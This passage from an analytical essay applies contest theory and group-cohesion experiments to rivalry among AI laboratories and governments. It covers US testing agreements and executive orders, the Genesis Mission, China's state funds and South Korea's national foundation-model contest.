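National security is a prize of this kind. If two American laboratories want their country to stay ahead of China, both get what they want when it does, whether or not they have formed a bloc. They have no reason to fight each other over that prize, so a bloc cannot reduce infighting. It only makes them more cohesive, which raises total spending from 50 to 100 for two pairs and, as in the earlier table, by more in larger groups. Each new member adds 100 to what the group can win, whereas a new member of a group that divides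 its prize only makes everyone's share smaller.

AI laboratories compete for both kinds of prize. Suppose that the same research spending counts towards a market worth 100 and towards national victory, which each laboratory values at P. If the four laboratories compete separately for the market, they spend 75 + P/2 in total. If they form two fully cohesive blocs that share the profits, they spend 50 + P. The blocs spend less than separate laboratories if P is below 50, half the value of the market, and more if it is above 50. Loose blocs that share the profits spend only 25 + P/2, which for any value of P is less than the laboratories spend when they compete separately.

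## Does rivalry make people more cohesive, and do cohesive groups spend more?

The calculations so far used assumed values for cohesion. How people behave determines whether a leader can raise cohesion by pointing to a rival, and whether members who care more about each other spend more on beating the other side. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately, and the evidence for the second is stronger.

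### From a summer camp to an orange grove

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged eleven and twelve to a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Sheremeta suggests this may be the earliest psychology experiment on conflict between groups. The boys arrived in two groups, which lived apart for about a week and took the names Eagles and Rattlers. The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other games, with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winners only. Within days the groups were trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins. When the staff asked the boys to name their friends, more than nine in ten of their choices were boys from their own group.

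We can't tell how much of the boys' loyalty came from rivalry, because they had lived with their own group for a week before they met the other one, and the staff ran no comparison camp without a tournament. A year earlier, Sherif had tried a similar experiment in upstate New York, where the boys made friends before the staff divided them into groups. They didn't turn on each other, even when the staff tried to provoke them, and Sherif ended the study early.

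Sheremeta describes a 1993 field experiment in which Erev and colleagues compared three ways of paying orange pickers. Some pickers were paid for what they each picked, some received an equal share of their team's earnings, and some received a bonus if their team outpicked another team. Output was 35 per cent higher in the team contest, and it rose over time there while falling under the other two schemes. But the contest also changed what each picker could earn, and a picker might respond to the bonus without feeling any closer to her teammates.

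### Rivalry or a shared target?

*No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (Jordan, Jordan and Rand, 2017) reports four online studies with 2,828 people that separated rivalry from the prize that usually comes with it. Each participant belonged to a group of ten, received 30 cents and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the ten. The control version ended there. In the contest version, two groups were compared, and each member of the group that contributed more won an extra 10 cents. In two further versions, a group could win the same prize without depriving another group of it, by beating either a total that another group had reached earlier or a randomly chosen total.

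The table gives the average percentage of their money that people contributed. In the fourth study, the prize was only a label, "gold-star contributor".

| | No prize | Contest with another group | Beat an earlier group's total | Beat a random total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52 | 65 | 70 | not run |
| Study 2 | 54 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| Study 3 | 59 | 74 | 69 | 72 |
| Study 4 | 58 | 71 | 72 | 72 |

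Every kind of target raised contributions, and depriving another group of the prize did not raise them further. The four studies combined had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points.

Selfishness explains little of the extra giving. Someone who put in 5 more cents got 1 back, a loss of 4 cents. A 10-cent prize would make up that loss only if the extra 5 cents raised the group's chance of winning by at least 40 percentage points. The target seems to have motivated people who already cared how their group did.

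Jordan and colleagues also asked participants how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another, won or lost money in a future study. On this measure, regard for the in-group was 0.35 in the control version and about 0.41 in the other three. Regard for the out-group was 0.17 in the control version, 0.13 and 0.16 in the versions with a harmless target, and 0.07 after a contest. The contest therefore raised *a* no more than a harmless target did, but it removed much of the goodwill towards outsiders that makes *s* negative. As the earlier example showed, such goodwill can hold spending down when cohesion is high.

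These games involved only mild rivalry, though, since strangers competed for a 10-cent prize and nobody could lose what they already had. Weisel and Zultan conclude from their own experiment that a threat from another group makes people cooperate within their group, while a mere opportunity to harm the other group does not.

ProSocial World's *Does Conflict Drive Cooperation?* (2017) describes an experiment that Gneezy and Fessler ran before, during and after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. During the war, players were more willing to punish those who contributed little and to reward those who contributed a lot. A shared target doesn't easily explain this, since the war threatened the players but offered them no prize for reaching one.

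### Does a foreign threat unite a country?

Claims about national unity often go back to Arthur Stein's 1976 review of research on conflict and cohesion. Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) cite it for the idea that external conflict increases internal cohesion. They consider this as one way a foreign war might affect citizens of countries that are not fighting. Stein concluded that conflict has this effect only if the group already had some cohesion, the threat affects all its members, and they believe that acting together will help.

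American political parties have moved further apart since the Soviet Union collapsed, which fits the idea that a common enemy had held them together. But domestic changes, such as the realignment of the southern states with the Republican Party, happened over the same period and could have had the same effect. Shorter-term evidence gives the idea little support. In Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012, the gap between the parties' approval of the president narrowed during security crises, but half of that narrowing had disappeared by the next poll, typically a week or two later. In Congress, the parties' language about hostile countries has followed the general trend in polarization, which was low in the early Cold War and has risen since the 1970s.

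Intelligence warnings about China did not reduce Americans' hostility towards the other party in survey experiments in 2019 and 2023. In 2019, a warning attributed to the Trump administration pushed the two parties' attitudes further apart. In 2023, warnings raised support in both parties for tougher policies on matters such as military spending and scientific exchange with China, whether they came from Trump, Biden or nonpartisan experts.

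The 2023 result suggests that rivalry can increase spending without increasing cohesion. Republicans and Democrats liked each other no better, but both became more willing to support measures against the rival. In the formula, this would be a rise in *v*, what each person has at stake, with no change in *a*.

Nicholas Sambanis has studied external threats in deeply divided societies. According to PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, these threats strengthen people's attachment to the nation, mainly by making them more hostile to outsiders. This resembles the fall in regard for the out-group that Jordan and colleagues measured in a game played for cents.

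### Groups in the laboratory spend far more than the theory predicts

*Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) is relevant to the second claim, that cohesive groups spend more. The experiment set individuals against individuals, individuals against groups of four, and groups of four against each other in Tullock lottery contests. Every member of the winning side received 1,000 points, including any who had spent nothing. The theory therefore predicts that each side will spend 250 points in total, a quarter of one member's prize, whatever its size.

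In another version of the four-against-four contest, members could punish teammates for holding back. In theory this should change nothing, because punishing costs the punisher something, so selfish members wouldn't do it and nobody would fear it.

Groups spent substantially more than individuals, and both spent more than predicted. Sheremeta reports that spending in this experiment, and in a similar one by Ahn and colleagues, reached up to five times the prediction, or 1,250 points per group here. With punishment it reached up to nine times, or 2,250 points. If both groups spent that much, they would spend 4,500 points on a prize worth 4,000 in total to the four winners.

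Cohesion alone cannot explain these peaks. In a group of four, full cohesion raises the stake from 1,000 to 4,000 and the group's spending from 250 to 1,000, which is four times the prediction. Spending five times the prediction also requires some spite, an *s* of 0.25. Full cohesion and full spite together give eight times the prediction, but groups with punishment reached nine. Members who expect their teammates to punish them for spending too little have a reason to spend regardless of how they feel about anyone.

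The ability to punish members may still benefit a group. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Sääksvuori and colleagues in which groups whose members could punish one another outperformed groups that lacked this option. Together with the result of Abbink and colleagues, this looks like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with punishment in place of cohesion.

In almost every group-contest experiment in Sheremeta's review, participants spent more than predicted. Part of the excess has nothing to do with groups, since the median overspending was 72 per cent among 30 experiments on contests between single players. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, some misjudge the odds, and some want to finish ahead of their opponent even if it costs them money.

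People also cooperate more than selfish players would in games without a rival, out of altruism or a sense of fairness. They may cooperate in a contest for the same reasons, but only with their own side. Another explanation is parochial altruism, which combines kindness towards one's own group with hostility towards others. Sheremeta considers it a good candidate, but most studies find the kindness while fewer find the hostility, and one comprehensive review called the evidence mixed.

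High spending has so many possible motives that it is not in itself a sign of cohesion. A player who values the pleasure of winning at 200 points spends exactly as much as one who counts an extra 200 points of her teammates' gains as her own. Group identity may also matter. According to social identity theory, a salient identity can blur the line between a member's own welfare and the group's. Talk within each group raises cooperation there and can make the contest more wasteful, while talk between the groups can make the contest less intense or even end it.

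Leaders can raise or lower their group's spending. In an experiment by Eisenkopf that Sheremeta describes, members generally followed their leader's recommendation. Groups spent most when the leader gained from high spending and least when the leader gained from low spending. Members were especially willing to follow leaders who received a fixed payment and had nothing to gain either way.

### Helping one's own side and hurting the other

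Spending in a Tullock contest helps teammates and harms rivals at once, so it does not show which of the two a member wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed a game that separates these motives. Each member of two groups receives some money and may keep it or put it into either of two pools. One pool benefits the giver's own group, and the other does the same but also takes money from the rival group.

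People gave more to the pool that harmed nobody. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* reports that a meta-analysis and several other experiments also found that people in such settings act more from a wish to help their own group than to hurt the other. When the same groups met repeatedly, offering the harmless pool significantly reduced conflict between them.

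The model's predictions about cohesive groups are limited because it lets a devoted member help her teammates only by spending more against their rivals. When people can also help their teammates without affecting the rivals, they do much of their helping that way.

People behave differently when every option is unpleasant. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group* (2022), people had to choose between a loss for their own group and a gain for the opposing one, and they preferred the loss. If the two sums are equal, someone who chooses the loss cares more about keeping a unit from the rivals than about keeping one for her own side, so her *s* is greater than her *a*.

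Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured the two weights separately. They describe a person's preferences as

u = x + α·x_i + γ·x_o

where x is the person's own payoff, x_i is a fellow member's and x_o is an outsider's. In the notation used so far, α is *a* and γ is −*s*. To find α, they ask people to divide money between themselves and a fellow member. To find how people weigh one group against the other, they take the chooser's own money out of it and ask for a division between a fellow member and an outsider. Earlier studies compared how much people gave to each, which made selfish people look unbiased because they gave nothing to anyone.

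In one study, 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played in groups of three against three fans of the other club. Each contribution helped the fan's own group and harmed the other. Fans who were more generous to their fellow fans contributed more, and so did fans who favoured their own side more strongly. Each of these two measures helped predict contributions even when the other was taken into account.

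This is more direct evidence for the second claim than any group's total spending, because the researchers measured the motive separately from the contribution. The effect is modest, though, as both measures, together with age and gender, explained 12 per cent of the variation in fans' contributions.

Generosity and favouritism did not usually go together. More generous fans tended to be less biased against the other club. Across all five studies by Böhm and colleagues, 43 per cent of observations came from generous people who treated the two groups alike, and 14 per cent from generous people who mildly favoured their own group.

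The Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025), a December press release on the same research, links each motive to a different cause. People who had experienced violence or threats were more helpful towards their own group. Discrimination against outsiders depended mainly on how intense people thought the conflict was, and the same person could be hostile to one out-group and friendly to another. If so, a speech that makes a rivalry sound fiercer could raise *s* quite easily, while raising *a* would take something closer to first-hand danger. However, Böhm and colleagues did not design their studies to establish the direction of cause and effect, and people may see more conflict because they were already more hostile.

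### Opponents from one's own group

Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, found that people compete more fiercely against members of their own group than against outsiders. They had expected the opposite, as one would if people favour their own group. In their contest, an attacker and a defender each receive 10 units of money and decide how much to spend. One unit is worth a minute of the average wage in their country. Whatever they spend is lost. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left.

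Nearly 13,000 people in 51 countries chose how much to spend against opponents from their own country, opponents from other countries and opponents whose country they did not know. They spent more against compatriots in both roles of the contest. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was in the same direction in every country. Spending also fell as the distance between the opponents' countries grew.

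The researchers repeated the contest with 552 people from Kenyan ethnic communities, including the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict with each other. People again spent more against members of their own community, but the difference was statistically significant only for defenders.

British participants played both this contest and a trust game, in which people could send money to a partner, who could return some of it. They sent and returned more when the partner was British, but they also attacked British opponents harder. How much a person favored compatriots in the trust game did not predict how much harder that person attacked British opponents in the contest. Romano and colleagues found that this extra aggression toward compatriots appears when people think resources within their group are scarce.

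These were contests between individuals with no teammates, so they do not test how a group behaves when it faces another group. But they count against the hope that allies who still compete with one another will hold back out of fellow feeling. In experiments by Ke and colleagues, allies also fought each other about as hard as strangers, or harder, once they had won.

### Cohesion without a rival

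Rivalry is not the only thing that makes groups cooperate, so a society that wants cooperation may not have to accept the conflict spending that comes with rivalry. In the studies by Jordan and colleagues, a random target raised contributions as much as a contest did and barely changed regard for outsiders. Sheremeta also cites experiments in which members cooperated more once they learned how their group ranked against others, although the groups were not in direct competition.

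Natural disasters also tend to increase shared identity, trust and willingness to help. Threats from other people may have a somewhat stronger effect, since people in at least one laboratory game cooperated more when experimenters presented the threat as human.

Sherif's last week in Oklahoma was a harder test, because the two groups were already enemies. Contact alone had not ended the hostility between the Eagles and the Rattlers, who threw food at each other at shared meals. The staff then set goals that neither group could reach alone, which Sherif called superordinate goals. The staff interfered with the camp's water supply, and all the boys searched for the fault. The two groups pooled their money to rent a film. When the truck that was to fetch their food would not start, both groups pulled it with the tug-of-war rope.

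No single task ended the hostility, but after several of them the share of friendship choices that went to the other group rose from under a tenth to about a quarter among the Eagles and over a third among the Rattlers. In the model's terms, both groups won or lost the prize together, so one group's spending on it could not come at the other's expense.

The circumstances favoured reconciliation. The staff chose problems that joint effort was sure to solve, the boys had similar backgrounds, and they had been enemies for only a few days. By the end, most of them wanted to go home on the same bus. When it stopped on the way, the Rattlers used five dollars they had won in a contest to buy malted milk for everyone.

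## Do lab–government blocs and national AI programmes fit the model?

In the experiments, researchers set each group's membership, what the winners would receive and the cost of a unit of effort. Nobody has set these for AI laboratories and governments, so whether the contest model applies to them depends on their agreements, spending and disputes.

### What the American bloc consists of

The oldest of several joint arrangements between the US government and the leading American laboratories concerns testing. In 2024 the Commerce Department first agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. NIST, the department's standards institute, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then its testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased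 models. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do. The new agreements marked a sharp change, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, because the White House had until then put speed before guardrails to beat China.

An executive order followed on 2 June. Trump had called off a signing in May to protect the country's lead, The Star reported in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most powerful new models. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director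 of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

The 30 days resulted from bargaining. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

In the contest model, a delay like this is a contribution to a group effort. The developer loses up to a month of sales, while the whole country, including developers who did not wait, benefits from better-protected hospitals, banks and utilities. A selfish developer would therefore leave the waiting to others. The order does not penalise this, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay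 out may lose ground in competing for government contracts and trusted partner status. Mancur Olson called such rewards selective incentives, because only contributors receive them.

The government presented the finished framework to a few large companies on 4 August and kept the text private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people expect this to help companies trying to catch up, since they will face fewer obstacles than the leaders. Others expect customers to prefer government-approved models, which would hurt companies outside the framework.

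The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September. Its signatories agreed that companies should run internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check those controls, and have an external auditor test whether they work. An independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. They accepted no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop their models. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding.

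Google, Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all of these arrangements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, and developers of open-weight models are unsure whether they could submit theirs for review. Washington has also recruited allied governments to Pax Silica, its framework for AI supply chains, and Fortune (2026) lists Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among the signatories. So the bloc has a clear core, but it is hard to say who else belongs to it, especially because of shared investors and suppliers.

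### Quarrels inside the bloc

Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems, and the government acted against it for doing so. The next day, OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department. Since February 2026 the department has been fighting in the federal courts to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The fullest list of such disputes is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration.

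On 12 June, ten days after the order had ruled out licences, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It received permission for a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Staffing has also caused friction. Axios reported that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was forced out as director of the government's testing centre after four days.

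These episodes resemble the experiments in which members could punish teammates for holding back. But in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, punishment made groups spend more on beating the other side, while the American government used its power to slow releases and win better terms for itself. A bloc can use the same tools to enforce caution or effort, so stricter discipline is not by itself evidence of higher conflict spending.

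OpenAI's contract fits the theory's account of competition within groups. OpenAI gained by signing the day after a teammate was punished, because the two compete for the same customers. A company that cared about its teammates' payoffs as much as its own would not have gained from this. American laboratories therefore compete with each other and with rival groups at the same time, which saved no resources in the example with four contenders.

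Members also disagree about how hard the group should try. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead. In laboratory experiments, members generally follow a leader's advice on how much to spend. In this case, the president recommended more effort while three of the most prominent company heads recommended less.

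But their companies didn't slow down. OpenAI launched new products on the day of the accord, and Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone, so this need not be hypocrisy.

### Paying into a common effort

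The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing in the United States to a common pot. The White House launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it with the aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Public money pays for the research teams. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, including a simulation of a fusion device and a tool for designing enzymes, as part of a first-year total of 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

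Companies also contribute. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that 11 partners have promised AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million.

Two chip makers thus account for more than 60 per cent of the total. This roughly fits Baik and Lee's theory, in which the member with the most to gain should carry the burden, since chip makers gain from any growth in computing. But in their model the other members contribute nothing, whereas all 11 companies gave something.

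One reason is probably that contributors get private benefits in return. Research teams that applied for the larger grants in one $293 million funding round had to include a private partner, and companies take part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations do. Researchers who learn to use one company's tools may keep buying them. A credit may also cost the supplier much less than its face value if the supplier has spare capacity.

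The sums are small compared with what the companies raise privately. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, and its $200 million is less than one per cent of that. The laboratories still spend nearly all their money on their own models, and the country benefits as a by-product.

Genesis also isn't mainly conflict spending. A better fusion simulation would be worth having even without competition from China, and it makes the prize larger instead of shifting it from one side to the other. Some of the cost may fall on people who never agreed to pay it. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission.

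### Sum, best member, weakest member

The formulas so far add up what each member spends. That suits computing credits in a shared programme, but not everything a bloc does. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that a group's result can also depend on its best or weakest member, and that the incentives differ in each case.

In the earlier example of two groups of five, each member of the winning side gains 100. If members' efforts add up, two selfish groups spend 25 per group, and two fully cohesive groups spend 125 per group.

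Suppose instead that only the highest effort in each group counts, as when the country with the strongest model leads. One selfish member spends 25 and the other four spend nothing, because a second-best model would not improve the group's chances. The total is the same as before, but now the members can't share it. If all five spent 25, they would spend 125 in total and the group's strength would still be 25.

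American laboratories do duplicate each other's work in this way, since at least three of them are building leading models at great cost. They do so because each wants the market for itself, not because of the contest with China. Some of the duplication is useful as insurance. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI had a new model ready to preview within two weeks.

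The security of model weights works the opposite way. If five laboratories hold models of similar quality, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so the group is only as secure as its least careful member. Spending more than that member does nothing for the group's security. If every laboratory spends 25, none gains by cutting back, because the group's security would fall too. But spending 10 each is also stable, because no laboratory can raise the group's security alone.

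| What counts | Example | Both groups selfish | Both fully cohesive | Who can free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Pooled computing power | 50 | 250 | Any member |
| Best member | Leading model | 50 | 250 | Everyone except the leader |
| Weakest member | Security of weights | Anything up to 250 | 250 | Nobody gains by it |

The two right-hand figures in the bottom row need explaining. When only the weakest member counts, raising group effort by one unit takes one unit from each of the five members, or 5 in total. At 25 each, that extra unit raises the group's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to the five members together. The gain equals the added effort, so members who cared fully about each other and chose a level together would settle on 25 each. Their group's total effort is then 125, the same as a cohesive group's under the other rules. Under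 this rule, unlike the other two, selfish members can also reach that level, provided that each expects the others to do the same.

Sheremeta compared all three rules in a 2011 experiment, with groups in which one member valued the prize more than the others. When only the best effort counted, that member contributed most of the effort and the rest largely free-rode. When the weakest effort counted, there was almost no free-riding and members chose similar amounts. When members' efforts were added together, everyone spent more than the theory predicts.

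Regular meetings, common standards and outside audits are therefore well suited to a weakest-member problem. A laboratory willing to match the others' precautions needs to know what they are doing more than it needs the threat of a penalty. The accord provides for all three, although its four layers deal more with what models do, such as hacking into other systems, than with the theft of their weights. The layers could still help everyone, because an accident at one company may damage the whole industry.

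A bloc's size also has a different effect under each rule. Suppose that each laboratory with a leading model has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 23 per cent with five laboratories and 40 per cent with ten. Recruiting another member adds to the bloc's computing power and may give it a better model, but it also gives thieves another target. A member whose models lag far behind adds less risk, since its weights are hardly worth stealing.

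### China: plans, funds and companies

China's government pays for more of the effort directly. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024 with money from the finance ministry and the large state banks, has capital of 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. A separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI companies followed in January 2025. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for spreading AI through industry, health care and public services. Much of this work, like Genesis, would be worth doing even without a rival.

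The model's third condition fails when the state pays part of the cost. If the state pays half, a unit costs a selfish member 0.5 instead of 1, and each group of five spends 50 instead of 25. Members still pay 25 between them, and taxpayers pay the other 25. This is the same increase in spending as when members gave their teammates' payoffs a weight of 0.25. A government with a large budget can therefore raise spending as much as mild cohesion would, without members caring more about each other.

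Free-riding persists. Buying Chinese chips contributes to national self-reliance by giving domestic manufacturers the revenue and experience they need to improve. But each company would rather leave that to the others and train its own models on better American chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. It would not have needed to if the companies had put the common goal first.

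China's laboratories are commercial rivals, as America's are, but several of them publish their weights. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as makers of open-weight models that come "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Publishing the weights solves the best-member problem inside the bloc, since every Chinese company can build on the strongest model for free, but every American company can too. The contest formula doesn't cover a contribution that helps the rival as much as one's teammates, because it assumes that each unit spent by one side lowers the other's chance of winning.

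Beijing also places burdens on its own side. Its 2026 legislative plan mentions accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, and the National People's Congress has listed such a law for review for the third year running, according to The Star. This weakens the argument that any American rule must give China an advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the paper that regulation need not compromise innovation.

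Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A partner country that uses Chinese models without helping to build them is closer to a customer than to a member of the group.

### South Korea: a contest run by the state

South Korea's government has organised a contest among domestic companies. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five consortia to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, with a budget of about 530 billion won (nearly $400 million). Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage each led a consortium that included smaller firms, chip designers or universities. The state supplies computing power, data and help with hiring. The ministry planned to assess the teams roughly every six months and drop the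 weakest until two remained.

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams. NC AI scored too low, and Naver Cloud's model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen, so the ministry did not accept it as independently developed. The ministry then opened a new place and in February gave it to a team led by the start-up Motif Technologies, which brought the number of teams back to four.

The contest model explains why an organiser might do that. If equal contenders compete for a prize worth 100 under the Tullock lottery form, three of them spend about 67 in total and four spend 75. The extra 8 is waste to the contestants, but a ministry that wants better Korean models benefits from the added effort, as a firm does when it offers a bonus to its best sales team. Losing teams also keep what they have built, so their spending is not lost.

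But judges decide the outcome, and spending more would not have saved Naver, which was eliminated under a rule about origin. That rule changed what counted as effort. Such rules can steer a contest away from the cheapest way of winning, which here would have been to adapt a strong Chinese model.

The four-contender example showed that choosing champions at home does not soften a contest abroad, but South Korea may not be in such a contest. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that the AI race is two contests. The United States and China compete to be first, while other states can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building a leading model at home. Open models have usually caught up with the frontier within months, and Späth advises these states to choose and diversify their foreign suppliers instead of trying to end their dependence on them. On that view, a Korean model is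 a form of insurance, and its value depends little on whether it outperforms other models.

### Using a rival to build unity

American officials talk about AI as a race that one side will win. The full title of the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* begins with "Winning the Race", and the June 2026 executive order refers to "global AI dominance". In September Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". The claim that one side will win matters to the contest model even if the race has no finish line.

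Spending in the model depends on the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing. If each member of the winning group gets 100 and the losers get nothing, a selfish group of five spends 25. If the losers still get 40 each, for example because they can use the winner's technology a few months later, the difference is 60 and the group spends 15. The same change would cut a fully cohesive group's spending from 125 to 75. Persuading people that the loser gets nothing therefore raises spending even if their feelings about their teammates stay the same. Späth's evidence that open models soon catch up points towards the smaller figures, although he thinks that being first is decisive for the two leading powers.

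Trump has cited the US lead in AI as a reason to refuse cooperation with China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He also said that the United States would not put the brakes on AI and compared warnings about its dangers to earlier "hoaxes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 2 October, The Star also reported his refusal to work with China on AI safety. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

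The refusal is not total, since the two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI and agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the channel as one of several modest results of the summit.

A leader can agree to restraint without reducing its chance of winning. A side that spends 30 against a rival's 20 has a 60 per cent chance. If both sides halve their spending, the leader keeps that chance and saves 15. Trump's objection, that China wants to "stop our progress", applies to a different kind of agreement, a freeze that would let the follower close the gap while the leader waited. The objection is also reasonable if one side could cheat without the other noticing, which is easier with software than with missiles. Neither problem arises with a proportional cut that both sides can check, which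 Trump did not discuss.

There is little evidence that race rhetoric unites Americans. In the 2023 survey experiments, warnings about China changed policy views but did not bring the parties closer. Events in 2026 fit that pattern. The heads of three leading companies called for a slower pace while the president was calling for victory, and some American lawmakers agreed with them, according to Al Jazeera.

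People who live near the data centres are not rallying either. Superville and Tang report growing alarm among Republicans and Democrats about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and many communities are trying to block new centres. They resemble the residents in Baik and Lee's airport example, who would lose if their region won. Trump has blamed China for the anger. Residents rejected that explanation in a report The Star carried in September, so appeals to rivalry may even irritate them.

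The accord is better evidence that rivalry can bring the companies together, but they committed to little. They avoided new regulation by promising to police themselves, and Amodei called the result only "a start". Race rhetoric seems to have worked mainly as an argument for reducing the burdens on the companies, as when Trump postponed the executive order in May.

Lower costs speed up development in this contest. Suppose lighter rules cut the cost of a unit of effort by a fifth on both sides. Each selfish group then makes 31 units of effort instead of 25, but still spends 25 and still has an even chance of winning. This faster pace is what worries people who want to slow down.

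The Chinese public hears the American story with the roles reversed. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said before Xi's visit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. One participant at the Shanghai conference told Fortune that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". If the public in each country believes its story, the odds of winning stay the same and both sides spend more.

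An appeal to patriotism that only half succeeds could lead to the most spending. In the earlier example, the two American and two Chinese laboratories spend a total of 75 + P/2 when they compete separately, where P is the value that each places on its country's victory. If patriotism leads each laboratory to count its partner's satisfaction at a national victory as its own, but partners still fight each other for customers, total spending rises to 75 + P. Cohesive blocs that share their profits would also spend the extra P/2, but they would save 25 by ending the fight between partners, for a total of 50 + P.

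### How well each case fits

The American bloc fits the version of the model in which members compete with each other and with an outside rival at the same time, and the government acts partly as a leader and partly as a punisher. Anyone who treated the bloc as a cohesive team would overestimate how much the laboratories do for the country's sake and miss the commercial rivalry that drives most of their spending. The free-riding part of the model works well for testing, delays and local resistance to data centres, where members visibly bargain over who bears the burden.

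**China's programme** fits the model if one adds a subsidy. State funds weaken the link between what members gain and what they spend, so free-riding reduces the Chinese side's effort less than the basic model predicts. China's published model weights fit poorly because they take a large effort to produce and also help the opponent. Outsiders see fewer internal disputes in the Chinese bloc than in the American one, so it may look more united than it is.

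**South Korea's selection**, viewed as a contest among consortia, fits the model best of the three cases. Each consortium's membership is formally recorded, an organiser has set the prize, and the contenders want to beat each other. The main correction the model needs is that judges pick the winner, so relative spending alone doesn't decide the outcome. The selection hardly fits as a contest between South Korea and other countries, because a country that can rent or download a good AI model loses little when someone else builds a better one.

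## Do AI teams trained against other teams fit the model?

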